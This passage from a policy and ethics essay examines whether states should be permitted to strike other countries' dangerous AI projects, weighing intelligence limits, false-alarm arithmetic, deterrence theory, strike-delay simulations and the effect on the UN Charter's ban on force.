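AI projects offer fewer decisive measurements. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres, which foreign intelligence services can track most easily, may be poor guides to progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. A better algorithm could also bring a laboratory much closer to superintelligence without any new construction visible to satellites. DeepSeek's R1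 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms and needed less infrastructure than their American competitors.

AI development is also spread out. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, several with more than one site, and others in allied countries. A breakthrough might happen before analysts could interpret the signs. Spying helps, but files that show how dangerous a model is may also show how to build it, so the target has good reason to treat the spying as theft. States may also spread false information to make their own projects look less advanced.

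Even with perfect information about a project, a government would have to decide how much progress was too much. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that building a bomb is a fairly clear and visible line to cross for countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers. But AI capabilities can grow in small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. Delaney adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than spying on its development.

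Delaney is more optimistic about the spying itself. He expects China to follow American projects closely, because it has capable intelligence services and American companies probably won't be secure enough to keep them out. He also thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would probably take months or years, giving China time to notice. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of the MAIM paper's co-authors similarly argues that fully automated research by thousands of AIs would probably run for months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

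If they are right, states would be less likely to overlook a very large project, but not necessarily better at telling a dangerous project from a safe one, which they must do to avoid false alarms. One side might also be able to learn more about its rival's projects than the other. AI Frontiers argues that China currently has the easier task because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although the models that Chinese companies publish openly reveal something about their progress.

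Prior suspicion has more influence when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented figures, that two analysts receive a report that is four times as likely to appear if a project is dangerous as if it is harmless. The analyst from a friendly country initially put the probability of danger at 5%, and the one from a hostile country put it at 50%. By Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, the friendly analyst should now put it at about 17% and the hostile one at 80%. Both have reasoned soundly from their starting points. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely to appear when the project is dangerous, they would reach 98% and 99.9%, and their initial disagreement would hardly matter. A photograph of a new data centre can't provide evidence that strong, although a uranium measurement sometimes can.

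Fear may also lower the standard of proof. AI Frontiers describes a government that receives hints of a rival's breakthrough and must either wait for better information or attack. If it believes waiting could let the rival dominate it permanently, it may attack on weak evidence. The rival can foresee this and may attack first.

### Nine judges and one harmless project

Letting each state judge for itself would cause trouble even if every government were honest and impartial. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, but each makes some mistakes in judging whether the action is a good idea. The action goes ahead if even one member favours it, so the decision tends to fall to whoever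 overestimates its value the most. The more members there are, the more likely it is that someone will act when the group would be better off if no one did.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that nine states can each strike any project in a given country, and that each has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all nine correctly leave a harmless project alone is 0.95^9, or about 63%. The chance that at least one attacks is

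1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%.

Suppose 100 such projects exist, of which two are dangerous. On average, the nine states would hit about 36 of the 98 harmless ones. Even if they also destroyed both dangerous projects, about 95% of their targets would have been harmless. To bring the overall false-alarm rate back down to 5%, each state would have to mistake only about 0.6% of harmless projects for dangerous ones.

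If the nine states shared all their evidence and made one judgement together, with the same 5% error rate, they would hit only about five in every 100 harmless projects. Real governments would fall between this case and fully independent judgement, because they sometimes rely on the same satellite photographs or believe the same defector. If only two states were able to strike, and they judged independently, the chance of a false alarm about a harmless project would be just under 10%. Cyber sabotage raises the risk of false alarms because more states can afford hackers than long-range missiles.

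If states misjudge rivals' projects more often than friends' projects, the rule would put a country with many enemies in far more danger than one with many friends, even if their laboratories were equally safe. Suppose that states misjudge 13% of harmless projects in countries they distrust and 1% in countries they like. A harmless project facing three hostile states and six friendly ones would have about a 38% chance of being hit, close to the earlier figure. The chance would be 71% if all nine states were hostile and 9% if all nine were friendly.

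The model exaggerates the risk by assuming that every state that raises a false alarm goes on to attack. Many would hold back for fear of retaliation or because the target was too well defended. But the model also counts only one judgement by each state, whereas intelligence services would reassess a project for as long as it ran, and each reassessment would be another chance to make a mistake.

Bostrom and his co-authors think that people in this position should be more willing to go along with what the rest of the group would do. A government that wants to strike could first ask why eight others have left the laboratory alone. It may have seen something they missed, or it may be the one that is mistaken. Their restraint is only weak evidence that the project is safe, though, because some of them may share the government's fears and hope that another state will act.

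### Whether bias counts against the rule

A defender of the permission can reply that states' biased judgments are a problem with how the rule is applied, not with the rule itself. Juries sometimes convict innocent people, often because of racial prejudice, but people don't conclude that murder should be legal. Likewise, a state that bombs a harmless laboratory has misapplied a rule that permits strikes only on dangerous ones.

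This defence fails for the open version, which permits even mistaken strikes if the attacker sincerely judged the project dangerous. It works better for a rule that permits strikes only on projects that really are dangerous. Once the facts are known, each strike can be judged soundly under that rule. But a state has to act before then, and only on its own opinion of the facts. Two governments that endorsed this rule would behave just as they would under the open version, except that the victim of a mistaken strike could afterwards say that the attacker had broken the rule. That would matter if the victim could obtain compensation, but it would not have prevented the strike.

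The moral tests also cover mistakes in applying the rule, not only its wording. O'Neill's version of Kant's test counts a rule's foreseeable results, including false alarms. Under Scanlon's test, the people inside a harmless data centre could object to the rule even if a perfectly informed attacker would have left them alone.

The comparison with murder trials supports this objection. Legal systems keep the law against murder even though jurors can be biased, but they bar the victim's family from the jury. They treat the choice of judge as part of what makes punishment acceptable, which is why outside review matters so much to the authorised version of the rule.

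Even under a ban on strikes, someone would have to judge claims of self-defence. Governments have often made dubious ones, and they are no more impartial about those than about rivals' AI projects. But an armed attack usually leaves wreckage and casualties that other countries can see, whereas a preventive strike depends on a prediction that may never be tested. The criterion version reduces this disadvantage by replacing the prediction with a measurement, such as whether a training run has exceeded 10^24 FLOP. A hostile government could still misread the evidence of how much computing a laboratory had used, but it would find it harder to treat its dislike of the country as proof of danger.

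None of this rules out every strike. If missing one project could kill billions, a government might knowingly accept many false alarms to avoid that. It would then have to weigh the harm from those false alarms against the disasters averted.

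## Would the world be safer if every state held this permission?

If every state openly held a permission to strike dangerous AI projects, each government would plan around the possibility of being attacked, and those plans could make AI development either safer or more dangerous. Weighing false alarms against averted disasters misses this effect, because it assumes that the same projects would go ahead in the same way whether or not governments expected an attack.

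### Kant's overgrown neighbour

In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant considers a similar policy, under which small states may unite to attack a neighbour that has grown powerful enough to frighten them, even if it has not yet harmed them. He tests the policy by asking whether it could succeed if the small states announced it, and he thinks it could not. The large state would attack first and could easily turn its opponents against one another, so the announcement would bring about the harm they feared sooner and more surely.

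The argument needs few changes to apply to AI:

1. A permission that every state holds is public, so any government with a frontier AI project knows that rivals may strike it.
2. A government that wants to keep its project can hide it, harden it against attack, hurry to finish it, or strike its rivals first.
3. Outsiders cannot check the safety of a hidden project. Only a heavier attack can stop a hardened one. A hurried project leaves less time for testing, and a first strike starts the fighting.
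4. Some governments would do one or more of these things before they would give up their projects.
5. So general adoption of the permission would sometimes cause the dangerous AI and the wars that it was supposed to prevent.

Governments have reacted differently to strikes on nuclear sites. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Syria, by contrast, seems never to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

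A defender of the permission can also point out that a government can make itself safe by stopping its AI project, while Kant's large state has no such option because it can't easily stop being large. If most governments would stop their projects under threat, the permission might prevent more dangerous projects than it drove underground. The argument therefore depends on how many would stop, which Kant's example can't settle.

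Kant did not treat publicity as a complete test. He noted that a state with overwhelming power can announce an unjust policy without defeating the policy's purpose. Two years later, in the *Doctrine of Right*, he even wrote that in a state of nature a weaker state may legitimately attack a neighbour whose growth threatens it. He was addressing whether the attack wrongs anyone, and he did not withdraw his earlier prediction of how the neighbour would respond to the announcement.

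### Fear of the other side's fear

A state may strike first even if it wants nothing that its rival has. The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or is frightened enough to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

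Some invented figures show how a permission could make this fear worse. Suppose that each of two states loses nothing if neither attacks, 20 if it attacks first, and 100 if its rival attacks first. If a state thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*, holding back costs it 100*p* on average, so attacking is better when

100*p* > 20, or *p* > 0.2.

As long as both governments regard strikes as outrageous, each might put *p* at 10% and hold back. If both then endorse a permission to strike, each learns that the other now considers an attack acceptable and might raise its estimate to 25%, even though neither has become more hostile. Attacking now looks better to both, and since each can work out that the other has reached the same conclusion, *p* keeps rising.

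A state in an AI race has less to gain from striking first than the householder facing the burglar. Shooting first disarms the burglar, but a state that destroys its rival's data centres leaves the rival with missiles and hackers that can destroy the attacker's data centres in return. The attacker could prevent this only by also attacking the rival's armed forces, which would begin a much larger war.

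The fear becomes more serious if the AI system is itself a weapon. If a nearly finished model could cripple a rival's missiles or cyber forces, its owner would have reason to finish it quickly, and the rival would have reason to attack before it was ready. Rendall and colleagues think worries about such a disarming attack could make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the worries were unjustified.

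### How mutual threats might prevent a race

Proponents of MAIM accept that rivals would fear one another, but they expect mutual threats to slow the race. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal by arguing that governments want to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence with or without permission. An open system of threats would let them start with small steps, explain their objections and leave time to negotiate, whereas without one they might attack suddenly. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models.

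The threat is supposed to work by making the race pointless. A laboratory needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a government has less reason to pay for it if rivals will probably ruin the training run. Nuclear deterrence depends on punishing an attack after it has happened. Under MAIM, rivals act before the project succeeds, so Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the threat needs a guaranteed second strike. They also don't think the victim has to know who attacked, since a laboratory that expects sabotage has a reason to slow down no matter who carries it out.

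A model of the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why a threat might be necessary. A simplified version goes as follows. Let *V* be the prize for deploying superintelligence first, *r* the probability that it causes a catastrophe, and *D* what each state loses in that catastrophe. A state that deploys first can expect

(1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*.

If it waits and its rival deploys, it gets no prize but still runs the same risk, so its expected payoff is −*rD*. The difference between the two payoffs is (1 − *r*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*.

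For example, if *V* is 100, *r* is one half and *D* is 1,000, the state expects to lose 450 by deploying and 500 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. If *D* were 10,000, it would still deploy, because it would expect to lose 4,950 by deploying and 5,000 otherwise. In the full model, a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The paper calls this range the "suicide region".

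A penalty that falls only on the state that races does not cancel out in this way. In the model, one such penalty, private liability, can deter unsafe deployment if it is well designed. The threat of a strike on whichever state was racing would have a similar effect. This is a real argument for the permission, because governments may race even when they all understand the danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja think threats would be useful even against a government determined to race. Rivals could push it towards safer methods by reserving their heaviest sabotage for the riskiest ones, particularly fully automated AI research. The government would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. But they do not believe a state would keep racing if it expected such a response.

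They also hope that threats would lead to inspections, and so to limits that rivals could check. Replying to Wildeford and Delaney's critique, a commenter defending MAIM suggests that states that valued stability might agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites and disclose how they were using it, so that their projects remained vulnerable. The threat would then help enforce an agreement that both sides preferred to an open race.

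In the suicide-region model, inspections slow the race while the technology is under development, but they add instability near the end, when one side could break out of the agreement and deploy. An agreement based on disclosure would therefore need a way to stop a government from expelling the inspectors just before its system was ready.

### Whether the threats would work

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. An attack is unmistakable, its victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to retaliate, retaliation will probably succeed, the weapons do not act on their own, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that AI sabotage fails four of these conditions because rivals lack a clear line to defend, a clear view of each other's progress, a reliable way to identify attackers, and a shared understanding of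 the rules. They are unsure whether it meets the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these conditions apply to a system based on retaliation, and that MAIM is not one. That answers the points about identifying attackers and surviving a first strike fairly well, but it answers the others less well. A state still has to notice a project before it can sabotage it, and a threat won't change a government's behaviour unless the government believes it. If the sabotage is anonymous, the victim may also retaliate against the wrong country.

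The state making the threat has to worry about retaliation too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so leave the data centres alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to argue instead that deterrence can work without a precise red line. Their evidence is that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly what attack would provoke a nuclear response. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may also protect the power plants beside data centres, which are among MAIM's proposed targets for cyberattacks.

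Rehman and colleagues make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that obeys the threat gives up the same AI programme that it would lose to sabotage if it defied the threat. If the losses are equal, it loses nothing more by defying the threat and might succeed. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, that sabotage stops the project 90% of the time, and that the attack does no further damage. Racing is then worth 10 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. To deter the state from racing, rivals would have to inflict further damage worth more than about 11 each time they stopped the project.

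States that threaten sabotage could make a failed race worse than never starting one by destroying expensive hardware or threatening assets unrelated to AI. Money already spent on chips would add to the loss. So deterrence might still work, but mild sabotage might not be enough. A more severe threat would deter more governments but would be more dangerous to carry out.

The sharpest disagreement is over what to compare MAIM with. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame it for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence, such as hasty attacks based on poor intelligence. They think rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperation. If that is right, a permission would add little danger, because states would attack one another anyway.

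But attacks are not yet normal. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments treat training an AI model as legitimate and a missile attack on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that international norms should become more accepting of efforts to disrupt the creation of superintelligence, and that states would then find their attacks easier to justify. If acceptance would make attacks easier, a general permission would change how states behave. On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a discussion of the MAIM paper, complained that the paper presents what its authors want as inevitable in an attempt to make it come true.

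Delaney puts rough numbers on the forecast. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these make about 25%. On the same figures, the chance that China attacks effectively and Washington refuses to back down is

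0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17%.

Not all of that 17% would be war, since the United States could continue its project in secret or respond with sanctions. Even so, these personal estimates give fairly similar probabilities to the threat working roughly as its supporters hope and to two nuclear powers attacking and defying each other.

Governments would also have to prepare for these outcomes in opposite ways. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see and sabotage the work without bombing it. A supporter of an American lead should harden the sites and promise severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version of the second policy, in which the government also conceals its progress. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. This harsher policy closely resembles the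 reaction Kant's argument predicts.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers a third course, in which the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller likewise would have Washington avoid disaster as AI advances and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. These policies could calm a rival that fears attack or domination, but they would help less if a laboratory were about to lose control of its system.

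### Who would attack whom

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and applies it to AGI. Political scientists usually explain such wars by a coming shift in power. A declining state may fight now if it expects the shift to be large and fast, doubts that its rival will keep its promises afterwards, and thinks it can win with losses it can bear.

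A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's view that escalation is unavoidable without cooperation. If war is unlikely now, a general permission can do little to reduce the risk of war and could do more to raise it. But these findings measure the risk of preventive attack, not the risk that an unopposed project would escape control, so they cannot show that leaving every project alone is safe.

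A general permission to strike might benefit the leading state more than its rivals. MAIM's supporters mostly imagine a lagging state sabotaging the leader to preserve a balance of power. But a lagging state would have to attack a stronger, probably nuclear-armed country before it was sure of the danger, while a state that already had AGI could attack from a position of strength. If the leader used the permission more than its rivals did, general adoption could help it achieve the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

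The early nuclear age offers one encouraging precedent for restraint. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted roughly four years, as Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recalls, and some Americans wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union was weak. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the country become an aggressor for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. No rule permitted such a war, and officials who opposed it could say that it would be wrong as well as dangerous. If every state had endorsed preventive strikes, they would have lost part of that argument.

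Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States or China would go to war over a rival's AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

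### How much time a strike would buy

If the target country could recover quickly from an attack, the permission would add little safety relative to its risk. A 2026 simulation estimated how long the United States and China would take to recover. It started from a forecast of each country's computing power and of improvements in algorithms, then removed some of the hardware and measured how much later the country would train a superintelligent model. It assumed that the target country would keep racing after the attack.

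Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's present computing power caused little delay, because more new chips arrive each year than the year before. Attacks on the factories that make and package advanced chips caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But those attacks worked best early on, because by the time AI systems showed obviously dangerous abilities, the defender would already have most of the chips it needed in its data centres.

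In the simulation, attacking the data centres and the factories together kept the strike effective for longer but added little to the peak delay. The attacker did best by destroying 90% of the existing computing power and then 90% of whatever the defender added each month. Even then, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. For strikes in general, the simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years.

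The defending government could shorten that delay by seizing the country's remaining chips. If it gave 90% of them to its leading AI company for research, it could nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the company might have more computing power than if nobody had attacked. An attacker that struck lightly to avoid escalation could therefore speed up the project it wanted to stop.

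A serious attack would require strikes on several dozen sites, many of them in a nuclear-armed state. China would find this much harder than the United States would, because its armed forces are less able to strike across an ocean and it would have more targets to hit. It would also damage its own AI industry by destroying factories whose chips it imports or smuggles. The same permission would therefore give the United States a far more usable threat than it would give China.

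The simulation covers only attacks on computing hardware. Hackers might spoil a model without destroying any chips, and private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that could be bombed, which would lengthen the delay. But the attack would probably drive the surviving work into secret, hardened sites under military control, where three years of work might do much less for safety than three years of open research.

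Even if strikes caused a useful delay, some advocates of stability might not want it. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI. In one essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable by ending the uncertainty sooner. If she is right, strikes that prolonged the uncertainty would do some harm even if nobody retaliated.

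### If everyone did, and if nobody did

In *Preventive War*, Luban argues against a general permission for preventive war on rule-consequentialist grounds, which means judging a rule by the results of its general adoption, including the mistakes people would make in following it. A ban will sometimes forbid a war that would have saved lives, but Luban expects a permission to have worse results overall, because leaders who misjudged a threat or wanted a pretext would use it to start many other wars.

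His argument is strong because rivalry is so common. Many governments have a neighbour whose growth worries them, so many could claim the permission at any given time. The permission would also give them a new reason to worry, because a rival could now attack them for what they might do later. A state that faces this threat may respond by using its own permission.

Luban was thinking of threats from armed states, so he mainly compared one set of wars with another. A runaway AI could do more harm than all the wars his rule would prevent. Someone who thinks such an AI is likely can accept his method and still conclude that the permission is better than a ban.

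In *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), Marcus Singer identified the logical difficulty with arguing that an act is wrong because it would be disastrous if everyone did it. He thought this was often a good argument, but not when it would also be disastrous if nobody did the act. If everyone did nothing but produce food, people would die of cold, and if nobody produced any, they would starve. It does not follow that producing food is wrong, or that everyone must do it. Singer called such arguments invertible, because the same reasoning supports opposite conclusions.

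If every state bombed AI projects that it thought were dangerous, states might fight constant wars over harmless laboratories, but if none ever did, one runaway system might kill everybody. If both risks are real, a government cannot decide what to do by considering only one of them.

If strikes were banned, governments could still act against dangerous projects by shutting down their own laboratories, inspecting each other's and withholding chips. To invert the argument, a defender of strikes has to show that these measures would fail and that strikes would succeed. The defender could also describe the act more narrowly, for example as striking only after every other measure has failed. For each narrower rule, the defender would then have to estimate what would happen if every state followed it.

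### When the permission breaks even

The invented example of nine states judging 100 projects gives a way to make such an estimate. The states strike 38 projects, of which two are really dangerous. Let *W* be the average harm from a strike, including deaths, retaliation and the loss of useful AI. Let *D* be the harm from one disaster, and let *q* now be the probability that a strike on a dangerous project averts its disaster. Assume for the moment that each dangerous project would certainly cause a disaster if left alone, and that the permission does not change how anyone builds AI.

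The strikes cost 38*W* and save 2*qD* on average. The permission breaks even when

*D*/*W* = 38/(2*q*) = 19/*q*.

A disaster has to be 19 times as bad as a strike if every strike on a dangerous project succeeds, and 190 times as bad if only one in ten does.

Human extinction needs a slightly different calculation, because it can happen only once. If each of the two dangerous projects would kill everyone, destroying only one saves nobody. If the two strikes succeed independently, both succeed with probability *q*², so the permission breaks even when *D*/*W* = 38/*q*².

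| Chance that a strike averts the disaster | Break-even *D*/*W*, separate disasters | Break-even *D*/*W*, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 152 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 3,800 |

When the danger is human extinction, *D*/*W* can far exceed even the most demanding of these ratios. If an average strike kills 10,000 people and extinction would kill eight billion, *D*/*W* is 800,000, about 200 times the highest figure in the table. The permission would still reduce expected deaths if each dangerous project had only a 1% chance of causing extinction and only one strike in ten worked, since the break-even ratio would then be about 19,000. Counting the people who would otherwise be born in future makes the case stronger still. This is why people who take extinction seriously are often unmoved by the number of false alarms.

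Nuclear escalation can reverse the result. Suppose each strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people. Each strike then adds 20 million expected deaths, which reduces *D*/*W* to about 400. Over 38 strikes, the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 32%. If both dangerous projects would certainly cause extinction, the permission now reduces expected deaths only if each strike has at least a roughly 30% chance of stopping its target. If each project has only a 1% chance of causing extinction, the permission does more harm than good even when every strike succeeds.

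A delay averts a disaster only if people also remove the danger in the time gained. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance that researchers learn to control such systems or that governments agree to stop building them. A three-year delay then gives a *q* of about 14%. If the attack makes both sides so secretive and hostile that the yearly chance falls to 1%, *q* is only about 3%.

The permission might also change the number of dangerous projects. Let *x* be the average number of additional disasters it causes by making governments hide or hurry their work. The permission is then worth having only if

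(2*q* − *x*)*D* > 38*W*.

If *x* is at least 2*q*, no value of *D* can make this true, because a worse disaster increases the permission's harm as well as its benefit. If one strike in ten works, *x* only has to reach 0.2, a one-in-five chance that the permission causes a single extra disaster. Someone who believes that AI could end humanity therefore has as much reason to worry about a reckless race as to want the power to stop one.

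But *x* could be negative. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that most governments would give up their most dangerous work under threat, the permission would prevent some disasters without a strike. With an *x* of −0.5, the permission would do more good than harm if a disaster was more than 76 times as bad as a strike, even if no strike ever worked. Kant's argument implies that *x* is positive, while MAIM's supporters expect it to be negative. Governments have too little experience of threatening each other's AI projects to show which is right.

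## Would strikes on AI projects weaken the general ban on force?

The UN Charter's ban on force protects every country, including the many that will never build a frontier AI system. A strike on an AI project could weaken that protection for all of them. The extent would depend on how the attacker justified the strike and how other governments responded.

### How an attack becomes a precedent

States make international law themselves, much of it by treaty. Most of the rest is customary international law, binding rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that law requires or permits it. States' conduct can also change what a treaty means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), anyone interpreting a treaty has to consider how the parties have since applied it, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. States could therefore narrow the ban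 in Article 2(4) without amending its text.

Suppose state A bombs a data centre in state B. A then gives a legal reason, normally in the report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires. Other governments accept the reason, reject it or keep quiet. If enough governments accept it for long enough, the reason becomes part of the law, and any state in similar circumstances, including B, may rely on it.

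Silence is the hardest response to interpret. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. If a government stays quiet because it fears the attacking state's tariffs, its silence is little evidence that it accepts that state's legal argument.

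The attacker's stated reason for a strike matters more than the damage, because the same damage could be justified under many different rules. If state A claimed that state B's model was hours away from crippling A's power grid, governments that believed the claim would only be applying the familiar idea of an imminent attack to a new weapon. If A instead claimed that any training run above 10^24 FLOP is a lawful target, it would be asserting a new exception to the ban, which would expose laboratories in several countries to attack.

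A might also give no reason at all. Israel gave none when it bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, and it did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51* (Kushwaha and Jaiswal, 2026) reports that some writers read the muted reaction as approval of attacks on secret nuclear sites. But Israel had made no legal claim for other governments to endorse. Covert sabotage of a training run would likewise do little to change the law. The announced airstrikes that Yudkowsky proposed could change the ban much more, because the allies would have explained why they thought they had the right to carry them out.

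### The argument over whether the ban is dead

Lawyers have long disagreed about how much violation the ban can survive. In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), Thomas Franck of New York University declared the ban dead. Its drafters had expected armies to cross borders and great powers to act together to stop them. After 1945, outsiders more often armed one side in a guerrilla war, while nuclear missiles made waiting for an enemy to strike first seem suicidal. The Security Council was usually deadlocked, so each state judged for itself whether its use of force was legal. Franck thought the superpowers had also given each other excuses. The United States had relied on a regional organisation to justify its conduct in the Caribbean, and the Soviet Union made a similar argument about its own bloc when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

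Louis Henkin of Columbia University replied to Franck in *The Reports of the Death of Article 2(4) Are Greatly Exaggerated* (1971). He thought Franck had counted the violations but left out the wars that governments decided not to fight. Ordinary war between states had become rare, and Henkin gave the law some of the credit. Governments that did use force still claimed to be obeying the article, and none wanted to declare it dead.

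Franck and Henkin had different ideas of what keeps a rule alive, so they could have agreed on the facts and still reached different conclusions. Franck considered whether a rule stops a powerful state that has a strong motive to break it, while Henkin considered how states behave most of the time and what they admit to owing one another. By Franck's test, a strike on an AI laboratory would confirm that Article 2(4) died long ago. By Henkin's, the strike would do serious damage only if it made governments more willing to fight over other things or to stop claiming that they obeyed the law. In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, Franck wrote that Article 2(4) had died again, which suggests that it had recovered from its first death.

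The International Court of Justice took a view close to Henkin's in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed the contra rebels and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours, and it claimed to be defending El Salvador. The Court rejected that defence. It also held that when a state appears to break a rule but appeals to an exception within it, that appeal serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception applies.

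The Court also said that the customary ban could change if a state relied on a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states shared its view in principle. The judges did not think this had happened over Nicaragua, because American officials had given political reasons for helping the rebels and had not claimed a new legal right to do so. A president who bombed an AI laboratory and said only that he had saved humanity would not have claimed a new legal right either, though his lawyers might claim one in their letter to the Security Council the next day.

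The Court's reasoning has a weakness. If every government that strikes early calls it self-defence, and other governments accept this, they will all be confirming the ban while widening the exception to it. Article 2(4) would then still be universally accepted as law but would forbid very little.

### When contested rules decay

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid at all. Disputes about application are normal and may strengthen a norm by clarifying its meaning, but widespread doubt about its validity is likely to weaken it. A government that calls a runaway AI an armed attack is disputing how the ban on force applies, while one that says the Charter has no authority over questions of survival is disputing whether the ban is valid.

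The effect on the ban would also depend on how other states responded. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that a norm can collapse when some states break it, nobody is willing to punish them, and others follow. The rule against unrestricted submarine warfare collapsed in roughly this way. A 1936 protocol forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany soon ignored it in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on it, citing similar conduct by the British and American navies.

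Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz are more optimistic. In *Why Norms Rarely Die* (2022), they argue that norms usually outlast even spectacular violations because wider norms and institutions support them. The ban on force has much more of this support than the submarine rule had, since the law on borders, conquest and treaties all depends on it. But a state able to bomb a foreign AI project would probably be too strong for anyone to punish, so other states would have to defend the ban mainly by protesting.

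### How governments answered the strikes on Iran

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what those protests would be like. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Israel told the Security Council that Iranian attacks were imminent, that this was the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb, and that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The United States, in its letter, relied mainly on the collective self-defence of Israel. Neither government claimed a general right to destroy dangerous technology.

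Few other states adopted their legal reasons. When the Council met on the day of the American raid, five of its fifteen members (Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone) doubted or denied that it was lawful. Only Israel, which was not a member, clearly supported it. American allies mostly talked about Iran's nuclear programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Australia's foreign minister endorsed the raid as action to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. According to OPB's *World reacts to U.S. strikes on Iran with alarm, caution* (2025), Britain's prime minister said the raid would alleviate a threat, France stressed that it had taken no part, and Germany's chancellor told Iran to negotiate. A government could say any of this without believing that the bombing was legal.

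Lawyers were more direct. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) called both countries' attacks manifest violations of the Charter. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie defended Israel's. One of their critics, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, observed that both sides still judged the attacks by international law, which Henkin would have counted as evidence that the ban on force survives.

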